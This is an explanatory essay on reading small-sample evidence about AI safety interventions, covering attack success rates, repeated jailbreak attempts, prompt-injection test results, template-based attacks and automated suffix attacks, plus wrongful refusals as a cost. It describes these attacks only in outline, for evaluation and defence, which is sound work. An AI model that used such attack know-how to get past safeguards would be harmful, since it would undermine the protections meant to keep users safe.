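# Reading small-sample evidence on whether an AI safety intervention works

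## What a safety test measures and the terms for judging it

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce harmful behaviour. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or put a filter between the model and its users. To see whether the change works, they usually attack the model with and without it and count the harmful answers. These tests are often small, commonly using only a few dozen attack prompts or a single training run. It is also common for the rater to know which model wrote which answer. How much such a result should change anyone's mind is a statistical question, and medical researchers have long worked on a similar one.

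In an invented example, a developer puts a chat model through safety training once. The developer then gives the same 40 attack prompts to the old and new models and collects one answer per prompt from each. One rater, who knows which model gave each answer, marks every answer as harmful or harmless. The old model gives 12 harmful answers and the new model gives 4.

The two models are the *arms*, or conditions, that the developer compares. The 40 prompts are the *red-team set*, a collection of prompts or attacks meant to elicit harmful behaviour. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, counted in a stated unit, that a rater or an automated judge scores as having produced harm. Here the unit is one answer to one prompt, and the rate falls from 30% to 10%.

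An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as one trial. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 31% and 89%. The first method got one answer per prompt. The second got 392, and the researchers scored the most promising one. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing harm on each try has about a 98% chance of producing it at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measure different things. Readers often can't check for this difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

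### What else could produce the fall

The safety training may well have cut harmful answers by two thirds, but several other things could have caused some or all of the drop from 12 to 4.

The developer's 40 prompts are a small fraction of what an attacker might type, and another 40 could have shown a different gap, or none. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), after further training on school maths problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a much lower harmfulness rate than the original model on one public prompt set, SORRY-Bench, and a higher rate on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, also found an effect of format. The same models answered the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, each with its own scoring method, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage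 points. The developer therefore has to decide what the 40 prompts stand for. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is harder to estimate, but it is usually what people care about.

A language model also picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and instructions on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different tries. At the highest temperature alone, 13% to 24% changed verdict within five tries. In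 a set of 40 prompts, that would be five to nine whose score could change from one try to the next.

If the safety training did nothing and each model had a one in five chance of answering any given prompt harmfully, each would average 8 harmful answers on the 40 prompts. The new model would still give at least 8 fewer harmful answers than the old one in a little under 2% of such tests. Luck in the answers is therefore a poor explanation of the whole gap, though it could easily explain part of it.

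The developer also trained only once. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which examples reach the model, and a number called the *seed* fixes them. Repeating the same recipe with a new seed produces a somewhat different model, so the developer's new model could have done well because of its seed even if the recipe is mediocre. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each of their training runs with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave harmfulness scores as far apart as 0.73 and 0.82 on 440 prompts, though random sampling of answers added to the spread. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 small models and studied why attacks succeeded more often on some than on others. The seed for the last stage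 of training, which includes the safety training, accounted for 19% of the variance (uncertainty range 11% to 37%), even though it changed only the order of the examples.

The rater's expectations can also skew the score. The rater probably expects the new model to be safer, and many answers are borderline, such as a refusal followed by half the instructions. Suppose both models gave 8 harmful answers. If the rater passed four doubtful ones from the new model and marked four doubtful but harmless ones from the old model as harmful, the count would be 12 for the old model and 4 for the new one. According to the James Lind Library, an online history of fair tests in medicine, comparisons without safeguards against this bias tend to overestimate a treatment's effect, and the more judgement the scoring requires, the more safeguards are needed.

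Finally, the developer may have run tests it didn't report. It may have tried other prompt sets, temperatures or versions of the training, and 12 to 4 may have been the best-looking result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that running one more configuration of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas the expense of human participants discourages researchers from trying many versions and reporting the best. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether models show anchoring, the human habit of staying close to the first number one hears, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the invented case, a fluke that occurs in just under 2% of tests will occur at least once in about one in six batches of ten independent tests, and a developer who publishes only the best of the ten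 will then publish the fluke. Selective publication doesn't always favor the safety intervention, since people who invent attacks would rather publish the ones that work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore treats neither academic attack papers nor providers' safety reports as an unbiased census.

### Random error and bias

These explanations call for different remedies depending on whether they involve random error or bias. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, distinguishes the two by what would happen if the same study were repeated many times. Random error would make the results vary between repetitions, while bias would make them wrong on average.

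More data reduces random error. Using four times as many prompts, drawn in the same way, roughly halves the scatter from prompts and answers. According to the James Lind Library's *The play of chance*, the number of events matters most. Here the events are harmful answers, and the example has only 16 of them among its 80 answers.

The kind of extra data also matters. Running 4,000 prompts through the new model would measure that model very well, but the result would still depend on luck in its training run. Only more training runs can average out that luck.

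Collecting more data does not reduce bias. Four thousand answers from the same hopeful rater would give a precise but wrong number. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge undercounts successful attacks on one system and overcounts them on the other, so the measured attack success rates average 46% and 60%. A larger red-team set would only make that false difference look more certain.

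The choice of prompts can introduce random error in one study and bias in another. If the developer drew the 40 prompts at random from a large pool, their peculiarities add random error. If the developer chose them because each had once succeeded against the old model, the old model's score is too high, and retesting that model would have shown some of the fall even without the intervention. Prompts that resemble the safety training data also bias the new model's score.

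The standard remedy for rater bias is *blinding*. *Blinding in randomised trials* (2002) defines it as keeping participants, investigators or assessors unaware of the assigned intervention, so that the knowledge can't influence them. Here the developer could remove the model names from the 80 answers and shuffle the answers before the rater sees any. The usual tool against selective reporting is preregistration, a public commitment to the hypothesis and the analysis before the data come in. Gringras, who preregistered the main study, describes the practice as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

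### Putting numbers on the fall

An *effect size* is how much the outcome differs between arms. The same counts in the example give several effect sizes. The attack success rate fell by 20 percentage points, or by two-thirds. The odds of a harmful answer fell from 12:28 to 4:36, an odds ratio of about 0.26.

A *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the 20-point fall, it runs from about 2 to about 37 points if all 80 answers are treated as independent. The 95% is the method's success rate over many studies, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value.

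The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the intervention did nothing. For these counts, common tests put it between 0.02 and 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the intervention did nothing, which also depends on how plausible the intervention was to begin with. As calculated here, the interval and the p-value account only for random error from the prompts and the answers, not for the rater's expectations, the use of a single training run or any unpublished tests.

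*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. Suppose the training truly lowers the rate from 30% to 10%, and the developer counts a p-value below 0.05 as detection. A study with 40 prompts per arm would detect the improvement only 50% to 60% of the time, depending on the statistical test, so it could easily miss a very good intervention.

### A model in the patient's place

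Medicine developed its trial methods after harmful mistakes. From the 1950s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilboestrol to pregnant women who had previously had miscarriages. They relied on theory and poorly controlled tests, although fair tests had suggested that the drug was useless. Millions of women took it, and some of their daughters developed vaginal cancer, as the James Lind Library's *Why treatment comparisons must be fair* recounts. Hormone replacement therapy was claimed to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but fair tests showed that it raised the risk of both in women over 60.

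Each trial method guards against a particular kind of error. Randomisation assigns patients to treatment groups by chance, so a doctor can't steer the healthier ones towards the new drug. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways bias enters a trial. Two of them closely fit the developer's test: assessors who know which treatment they are judging, and a reported result picked from several measurements or analyses.

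Some AI research can use these methods almost unchanged. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to studies that randomly give people access to an AI system or withhold it, where the participants are still human. In a test of a safety intervention, the subject is a model instead of a patient, which changes two things.

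A developer can copy a model exactly, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug in the same month. The developer can keep the old model, send it the same prompt as the new one, and repeat this from a fresh start as often as the budget allows. This largely removes the equivalent of differences between patients, which are the main reason for randomising drug trials. But the copying only works on a finished model. Chang and colleagues retrained one of their models twice with the same seed and starting weights. The reruns agreed with the original and with each other on which attacks succeeded barely more than runs with different seeds did. Tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations were enough to make the two reruns differ. Testing a thousand copies of the new model therefore measures only one training run and doesn't show what the next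 run of the same recipe would produce.

The second change makes the job harder, because attackers adapt. Most medical treatments don't face an opponent who reads about them and looks for a way around them, but a safety intervention does. Someone who meets a refusal will rephrase, switch languages or try something else, while the developer's 40 prompts stay the same. The fall from 12 to 4 is evidence about those 40 attacks, but the intervention could still offer no protection against a person who keeps trying. Adaptation also changes what counts as one observation. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has run one trial by Kaur's accounting.

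This suggests an order for appraising such a result. A reader can start by writing down the claim, because "this model gives fewer harmful answers to these prompts" needs far less evidence than "this training method makes models safer". The next step is to count the independent observations that bear on the claim. For the broader claim, the example has only one, because it has one training run. The intervals, tests and sample sizes all depend on this count. The reader can then look for bias in the rater or judge and in the rest of the design, because the interval doesn't account for it. The decision about the intervention comes last, and it depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence.

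## Stating the claim and choosing the effect size

In the running example, "the safety training works" could mean that the new model gives fewer harmful answers to these 40 prompts, to other prompts of the same kind, to an attacker who keeps trying, or to the public after release. Each claim concerns a different *target quantity* (or estimand), the number a researcher would get from a test with no error. The developer's test directly measures only the quantity for the 40 prompts, and the other claims need further assumptions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces NIST's draft guidance from January 2026, puts defining the objective before running the test or analysing it. NIST also accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

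### These prompts, or prompts like them

NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of questions *generalized accuracy*. In the technical report that these terms come from, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues ran 22 language models on three benchmarks. The two estimates looked similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

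The extra width comes from the random draw of prompts. Suppose the old model's 12 harmful answers in 40 came from 12 prompts that always get a harmful answer and 28 that never do. Rerunning the test on the same prompts would give 12 every time, so the rate on this set has no uncertainty. But a new draw of 40 prompts might easily contain 8 that get harmful answers, or 16. For the wider population of prompts, the 95% margin is about 14 percentage points either way.

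Now suppose that every prompt has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer. The count then varies as much on a rerun as on a new set, and the margin is about 14 points for both targets. With one answer per prompt, the developer can't tell which situation it is in. The usual formula gives 14 points in either case, which is right for a claim about prompts of this kind but may be much too wide for a claim about these 40.

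Running each prompt many times gives a precise estimate of the rate on those prompts, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which prompts were chosen. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a case from coding tests in which researchers ran each problem repeatedly and pooled the runs. The resulting interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Ye recommends estimating the rate on the fixed problems when comparing two models on the same published benchmark, and the rate across the population of tasks when the problems are meant to represent that population.

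A claim about a training method nearly always needs the wider target, "prompts of this kind", which includes only prompts that the developer could have drawn in the same way. If all 40 came from one public collection of English prompts, the wider interval allows for other prompts from such a collection, but not for requests in Hindi or attacks invented later. Hierarchical models, which estimate how much prompts differ from one another, can narrow the interval by making more assumptions, but the result still applies only to the same kind of prompts.

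### Differences, ratios and odds

A 20-point difference, an odds ratio of 0.26 and a rate ratio of 0.33 (the new rate divided by the old one) all correctly describe the result in the running example, but each can mislead.

An intervention that cuts the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.1% has a rate ratio of 0.5, so its developer can truthfully announce that it halves harmful answers. But it prevents one harmful answer per 1,000 attempts, while the training in the running example prevents 200. Readers can't see this difference if they are given the ratio without the starting rate. They also can't see how little evidence there may be. With 1,000 prompts per arm, a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% means two harmful answers became one, and the difference would disappear if the rater had judged a single answer differently.

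The difference has the opposite weakness of making an important effect look negligible. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to 10,000 harmful answers over ten million attempts, and for some harms even one is serious. A difference also doesn't transfer to a setting with a different starting rate, since no intervention can take 20 points off a rate of 5%.

The size of a ratio also depends on whether one counts harmful or harmless answers. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model), Anthropic reports harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests, against 97.46% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The harmless rate fell by about 1% of its former value, while the rate of responses that weren't harmless rose by 44%, from 2.54% to 3.66%. Anthropic describes the new harmless rate as "slightly below"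 that of recent models, and a critic could write "44% more harmful answers" from the same table. The difference is 1.1 percentage points whichever answers one counts.

An odds ratio avoids this problem. In the running example, counting harmless answers instead of harmful ones turns 0.26 into its inverse, 3.86. This symmetry is one reason statistical models often use odds. But most people read an odds ratio as a ratio of rates, so they would take 0.26 to mean that the rate fell by 74%, when it fell by 67%. The error is larger when attacks usually succeed. A fall from 90% to 60% has an odds ratio of 0.17, although the rate fell by only a third. For rare harms the two ratios are nearly equal, and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% has an odds ratio of 0.50.

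Publishing the counts is the best protection. A reader can work out all three measures from "12 of 40 and 4 of 40", but can't tell from "a 67% reduction" how many prompts there were.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

All of these measures assume that the two rates can be meaningfully compared. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that in published work on attacks they often can't be, because a meaningful comparison has to meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the quantities the rates are meant to measure be worth comparing, and *measurement validity* requires that each rate actually measure its intended quantity. Their analogy is a trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Enrolling more patients would make that comparison more precise but wouldn't make it useful.

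Their remedy is to write down a threat model before testing: which answers count as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and what conditions the attacker works under, such as the number of tries. Published comparisons contain errors in each of these parts.

**Attempt budgets.** Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large study of 17 attack methods, which gave each method about 50 attempts per prompt and counted a success if any attempt worked. The baseline, the same harmful requests without any attack, got a single attempt. On one Llama 2 model, the baseline scored 31% and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts at a high temperature, they got 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of the attacks may have come from the extra attempts.

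If a prompt has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer on each independent try, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The average of this probability over many prompts depends on how *p* varies among them. The table applies three possible distributions of *p* to the running example. In all three, the average rate of harmful answers on a single try is 30% for the old model and 10% for the new one.

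| How the prompts differ | 1 try (old / new) | 10 tries (old / new) | 100 tries (old / new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally vulnerable | 30% / 10% | 97% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Vulnerability varies widely | 30% / 10% | 74% / 34% | 93% / 57% |
| Some always work, the rest never do | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |

If all prompts are equally vulnerable, the safety training delays persistent attackers but doesn't stop any of them. If some prompts always work and the rest never do, the 20-point benefit remains no matter how many times an attacker tries. The developer's data include only one answer per prompt, so they are consistent with every row of the table.

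The middle row uses a model from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that vulnerability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of prompts still unbroken after *N* tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where a small α means that many prompts are almost impossible to break. In the table, α is 0.6 for the old model and 0.2 for the new one. Using 100 tries per prompt, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the number of tries can change which attack ranks higher. An attack that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try but better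 by the fifteenth.

Real results tend to look like the middle row. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan tested the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the success rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

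The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. For the later Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A buyer who wants to know how much the safeguards help against a persistent attacker needs the comparison at 200 attempts rather than the first-attempt rate.

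A prompt set can also contain requests that aren't harmful. The study of 17 attacks used 160 prompts that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but these rates are less alarming because only one of the prompts clearly called for a violation.

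Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were easier. Prompt sets also change over time. Anthropic notes that routine updates to its tests made scores for its older models differ from those in earlier system cards, so readers should compare models within one card rather than across cards.

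**Definitions of success.** Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none; most of the others took one from earlier work or let the automated judge decide what was harmful. To see how much this matters, the researchers collected 1,040 answers from two Llama models under the same attack and had eight automated judges score them all. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

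One judge put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, although that gap wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Another put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 the weaker model. A human annotator found almost no difference. Some of the disagreement came from judge errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs, and some came from judges measuring different things. One judge counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, while others looked for text that was unsafe or that actually did what the attacker asked. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, it hasn't refused, but it has harmed nobody. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one judge's five-point scale, it was 4.6% when counting scores of 3 and above and 1.3% when counting only 5s.

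The 20-point difference in the running example is a reasonably fair comparison, since both models got the same prompts, one try each and the same rater. Comparing the new model's 10% with a rival company's published 15% would be less reliable, because the rival may have used different prompts, a different number of tries or a different rater.

### From a test score to harm in use

The claim people care about most is that fewer users come to harm or cause it. The developer has measured only the model's answers to prompts, and hopes that they correlate with harm.

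Medical researchers call such a stand-in a *surrogate outcome* and have learned to distrust it. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with those irregularities died more often. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found more deaths among patients who took the drugs than among those on placebo.

Kaur applies the lesson to red teaming. A proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Suppose a model fails on one type of request that is very rare in the test but makes up most requests in practice. The model can pass the test perfectly and still fail most of its users. Without an assumption that links test prompts to real requests, even a perfect score puts no upper limit on harm in use.

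There is some evidence that the link is weak. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of shared wording, the attack prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary use, and the attack prompts may be much closer to what real attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

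Two tests of the same risk can disagree. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to 99.67% of risky single messages and Opus 5 to 99.28%. In longer simulated conversations, Mythos 5 responded appropriately throughout in 54% of cases and Opus 5 in 69%. The margins of error on the longer test are wide (14 and 9 points), so the reversed order of the two models could be chance, but the drop from above 99% is far too large to be. The two tests use different scoring rules, but a reader could not have predicted the conversation scores from the single-message scores alone.

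*EvalSafetyGap* suggests testing a proxy by naming it and an independent target outcome, changing the model while holding the rest of the protocol fixed, and checking whether the proxy and the target change together. The developer could train several versions of its model with more or less safety training, score each on the 40 prompts, and have outside attackers pursue new harmful goals against each. If the versions that give fewer harmful answers also resist the attackers better, that is some evidence that the 40 prompts can serve as a surrogate for resistance to attack. Measuring harm in use would still require data from use, such as confirmed cases of misuse per million conversations. A correlation between score and harm across unrelated models is weaker evidence, for the same reason that the heartbeat data were.

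### What the intervention costs

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the claim that an intervention works usually also includes the claim that the model remains about as useful as before. Safety can improve while usefulness declines. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity-related coding tests the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also wrongly refuses more often.

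Suppose the developer in the running example also sends 60 harmless requests to each model. The old model wrongly refuses 3 and the new one 5. The difference is not significant on a standard test (the p-value is about 0.7), and the developer reports "no loss of usefulness".

The data don't support that. Wrongful refusals rose from 5% to 8.3%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 14. The results are therefore compatible with a rise of ten points, which would triple the rate. The test found no statistically significant difference because 60 requests per model are too few to detect a difference of this size reliably. By the developer's reasoning, a smaller study would be better evidence of harmlessness, because it would be less likely to detect a difference.

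Medical researchers handle such claims with a *non-inferiority* test, which reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that the new treatment is not unacceptably worse only if the whole interval lies on the safe side of that margin. The developer's result fails with a margin of five or ten points. It would pass with a margin of 15 points, but that would let wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 20%, which few users would consider no loss. The margin has to be set before the results are known because it is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. It also has to be read alongside the starting rate, since a one-point margin is strict if the old model wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests but very loose if it refused 0.35%.

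The same test applies when a company calls a new model's safety "comparable" to the old one's, as Anthropic does for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on child safety. In longer simulated conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), Opus 5 behaved appropriately 86% of the time, give or take 4 points, and Opus 4.8 did so 89% of the time, give or take 3. If those are independent 95% margins, the new model could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 2 points better. Whether that counts as comparable depends on how large a difference the company would accept, which it doesn't state.

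Costs and benefits also apply to different numbers of people, so they are best compared using absolute differences. Opus 5 gave more harmful answers than Opus 4.8 but wrongly refused fewer sensitive but harmless requests, 0.09% against 0.35%. If users sent 50 such harmless requests for every harmful one, then for every 1,000 harmful requests, Opus 5 would give about 11 more harmful answers and make 130 fewer wrongful refusals. Someone would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and the ratios of 1.44 and 0.26 would not help with that decision.

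## Counting independent evidence across prompts, attackers and training seeds

The intervals so far have treated each of the developer's 40 prompts as a separate piece of evidence. Whether that is right depends on the claim. A sample size counts draws from the group that the claim is about, so a claim about other prompts needs many prompts, and a claim about other training runs needs many training runs. The same 80 answers therefore give very different sample sizes:

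| Claim | What has to vary | How many the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| The new model gives fewer harmful answers to prompts of this kind | Prompts | 40, or fewer if they resemble one another |
| The new model holds up better against people who keep trying | Attack campaigns | None |
| The safety training makes this chat model safer | Training runs | 1 |
| The safety training makes chat models safer | Starting models | 1 |

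### Prompts built from the same template

Attackers often write one template, such as a scene from a novel in which a chemist explains a procedure, and fit several harmful requests into it. If the template gets the model to comply with one request, it will probably work with the next, so the second result adds less information than the first.

The *design effect* is the factor by which such grouping inflates the variance of an average. For groups of *m* observations, any two of which have correlation ρ, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. This is because the variance of a group's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. If the observations were independent, only the *m* variances would remain, and dividing the first sum by the second gives the formula. The number of observations divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*,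 the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average.

Suppose the developer built its 40 prompts from 8 templates, with 5 requests in each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 40 prompts give about as much information as 18 independent prompts. The margin of error on the old model's 30% grows from about 14 percentage points to about 21.

The uncertainty in the 20-point fall depends on the correlation between the prompt-by-prompt differences, because a template that works equally well on both models cancels out in the subtraction. If that correlation is also 0.3, the interval for the fall, which was about 2 to 37 points, widens to roughly −5 to 45 points, and the result would be compatible with training that did nothing.

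Adding requests to the same templates helps little. With 400 prompts from the 8 templates, the effective sample size is about 25, and it cannot exceed 8 / 0.3, or about 27, however many prompts are added. Forty prompts from 40 unrelated templates would be better evidence than these 400.

Public prompt sets have this structure too. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts from the HarmBench collection, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates. If ρ were 0.3 within templates, the effective sample size would be about 260, and lower still because the requests also repeat. If nobody has reported ρ, readers can still assume that the effective sample size normally lies between the number of templates and the number of prompts.

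### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Several answers to one prompt form a group in the same way. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five sampled answers per prompt. The right denominator for the 4 is unclear. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful answers among 1,640, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per answer. The rate per prompt would be 1.2%, but that would be the success rate of an attacker who gets five tries at each prompt. However failures were counted, the evidence about new prompts comes from at most 328 independent observations rather than 1,640.

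Repeated outputs from the same prompt can be substantially correlated. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied whether unsafe pictures in the training data make an image generator less safe. In one check, they generated 16 images from each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the images was unsafe, for 2% all of them were, and for most of the rest the result varied from image to image. The overall unsafe rate was 15.6%, with a published margin of 1.1 points, which matches the margin calculated by treating all 4,096 images as independent.

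That margin is reasonable for a claim about those 256 prompts. For new prompts of the same kind, the published percentages imply a margin of at least 2.4 points. They also imply that results for two images from the same prompt had a correlation of about 0.25 or more, so the 4,096 images provided only as much evidence as fewer than 900 independent ones would have.

### Attackers who learn as they go

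Kaur counts a series of linked probes from one expert as a single trial, or campaign. The probes share the expert's skill, ideas and choice of target, and later probes depend directly on earlier ones. The natural outcome to record is whether the campaign succeeded within its limit on time or attempts.

Suppose five testers send 100 probes each. Four elicit no harmful answers, but the fifth discovers a trick on the 91st probe and reuses it successfully on the remaining nine. The harmful-answer rate is then 10 in 500, or 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4% if the probes are independent. Counted by tester, the success rate is one in five, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.5% to 72%. The narrow interval is misleading because the 2% depends on how many times the fifth tester repeated a trick that already worked. Had the tester stopped after the first success, the rate would have been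 0.2%, although the model would have been just as easy to break.

Even five campaigns may amount to fewer than five independent tests. Testers from one firm may use the same methods, and testers who share notes are closer to a single team. To support a claim about attackers in general, the developer would want testers with different backgrounds who work separately.

Automated attacks have a similar problem. One common method, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used strings found on one original model to attack every retrained version. The comparison is fair because all the versions faced the same strings, but it gives little evidence of how a fresh search against each version would have gone. The paper therefore also includes three attacks that start over against each model.

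What an attacker learns from one model may also apply mainly to that model. Chang and colleagues tested 91 attack templates. When two models shared the same pretraining but had separate runs of the final training stages, the template that worked best on one was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs. When the models came from different runs of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, this was true in 27% of pairs. A developer who blocks the best attack on one model may therefore have blocked a less effective attack on the next.

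### Why more prompts can't replace training runs

For a claim about the training recipe, the luck of each run adds a further source of variation. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula that separates it from the others. The study trained small game-playing agents on grid maps, but the arithmetic is the same with prompts in place of maps. For *S* training runs, *P* prompts and *R* answers to each prompt from each run, the variance of an arm's average score is

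*A*/*S* + *B*/(*S* × *P*) + *C*/(*S* × *P* × *R*) + *D*/*P*

Here *A* is the variance between seeds, *B* arises because different runs have different weak spots, *C* is the randomness of the answers, and *D* is the variation in difficulty between prompts. The *D* term matters for claims about new prompts, but it cancels when comparing two arms that answer the same prompts.

*A* is divided only by the number of runs, so testing a single trained model on more prompts does not reduce it. Reveron-Fonseca states the rule for comparing agents: "The unit of analysis is the training seed; maps are not replicates."

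The table gives 95% margins, in percentage points, for the difference between the arms when the developer trains both. It assumes that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, that the average attack success rate is 20%, and that every run gets its own fresh prompts.

| Runs per arm | 40 prompts per run | 400 prompts per run | 4,000 prompts per run | 40,000 prompts per run |
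|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±20.7 | ±12.4 | ±11.2 | ±11.1 |
| 3 | ±12.0 | ±7.2 | ±6.5 | ±6.4 |
| 10 | ±6.6 | ±3.9 | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |

Going from 40 prompts to 400 is well worth it, even with one training run. Beyond that, extra prompts barely reduce the margin of error. Ten runs with 40 prompts each use only 400 answers per arm, yet they give a much smaller margin than one run with 40,000. Training runs cost far more than answers, which is why so many studies have thousands of answers but only one run.

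The number of runs a study needs also depends on how it scores them. Reveron-Fonseca retested each of 60 training runs three times and found that about ten seeds shared by both arms would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. When the outcome was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had acquired the task, 76% of the variation was noise from the testing itself, and detecting the same gap would have required about a hundred seeds. A safety study that reports only whether each model "passed" probably wastes information in the same way.

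### What repeated training runs have shown

The 4 points in the table are an assumption, and measured values vary widely. In one of the more alarming results, from outside safety, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They spent several weeks building new training datasets to raise the scores, and only then repeated one configuration with three seeds. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured until then, and they had to withdraw five conclusions.

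The test had a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged the training noise to be roughly twice as large. But three runs give only a rough estimate of that noise, since their standard deviation of 4.4 points had a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The two good scores and one bad one also look more like a training recipe that occasionally fails than like even scatter. Other outcomes hardly varied across the three models, and all three reasoned in Greek equally consistently. So the seed can matter a lot for one measure and very little for another, even in the same models.

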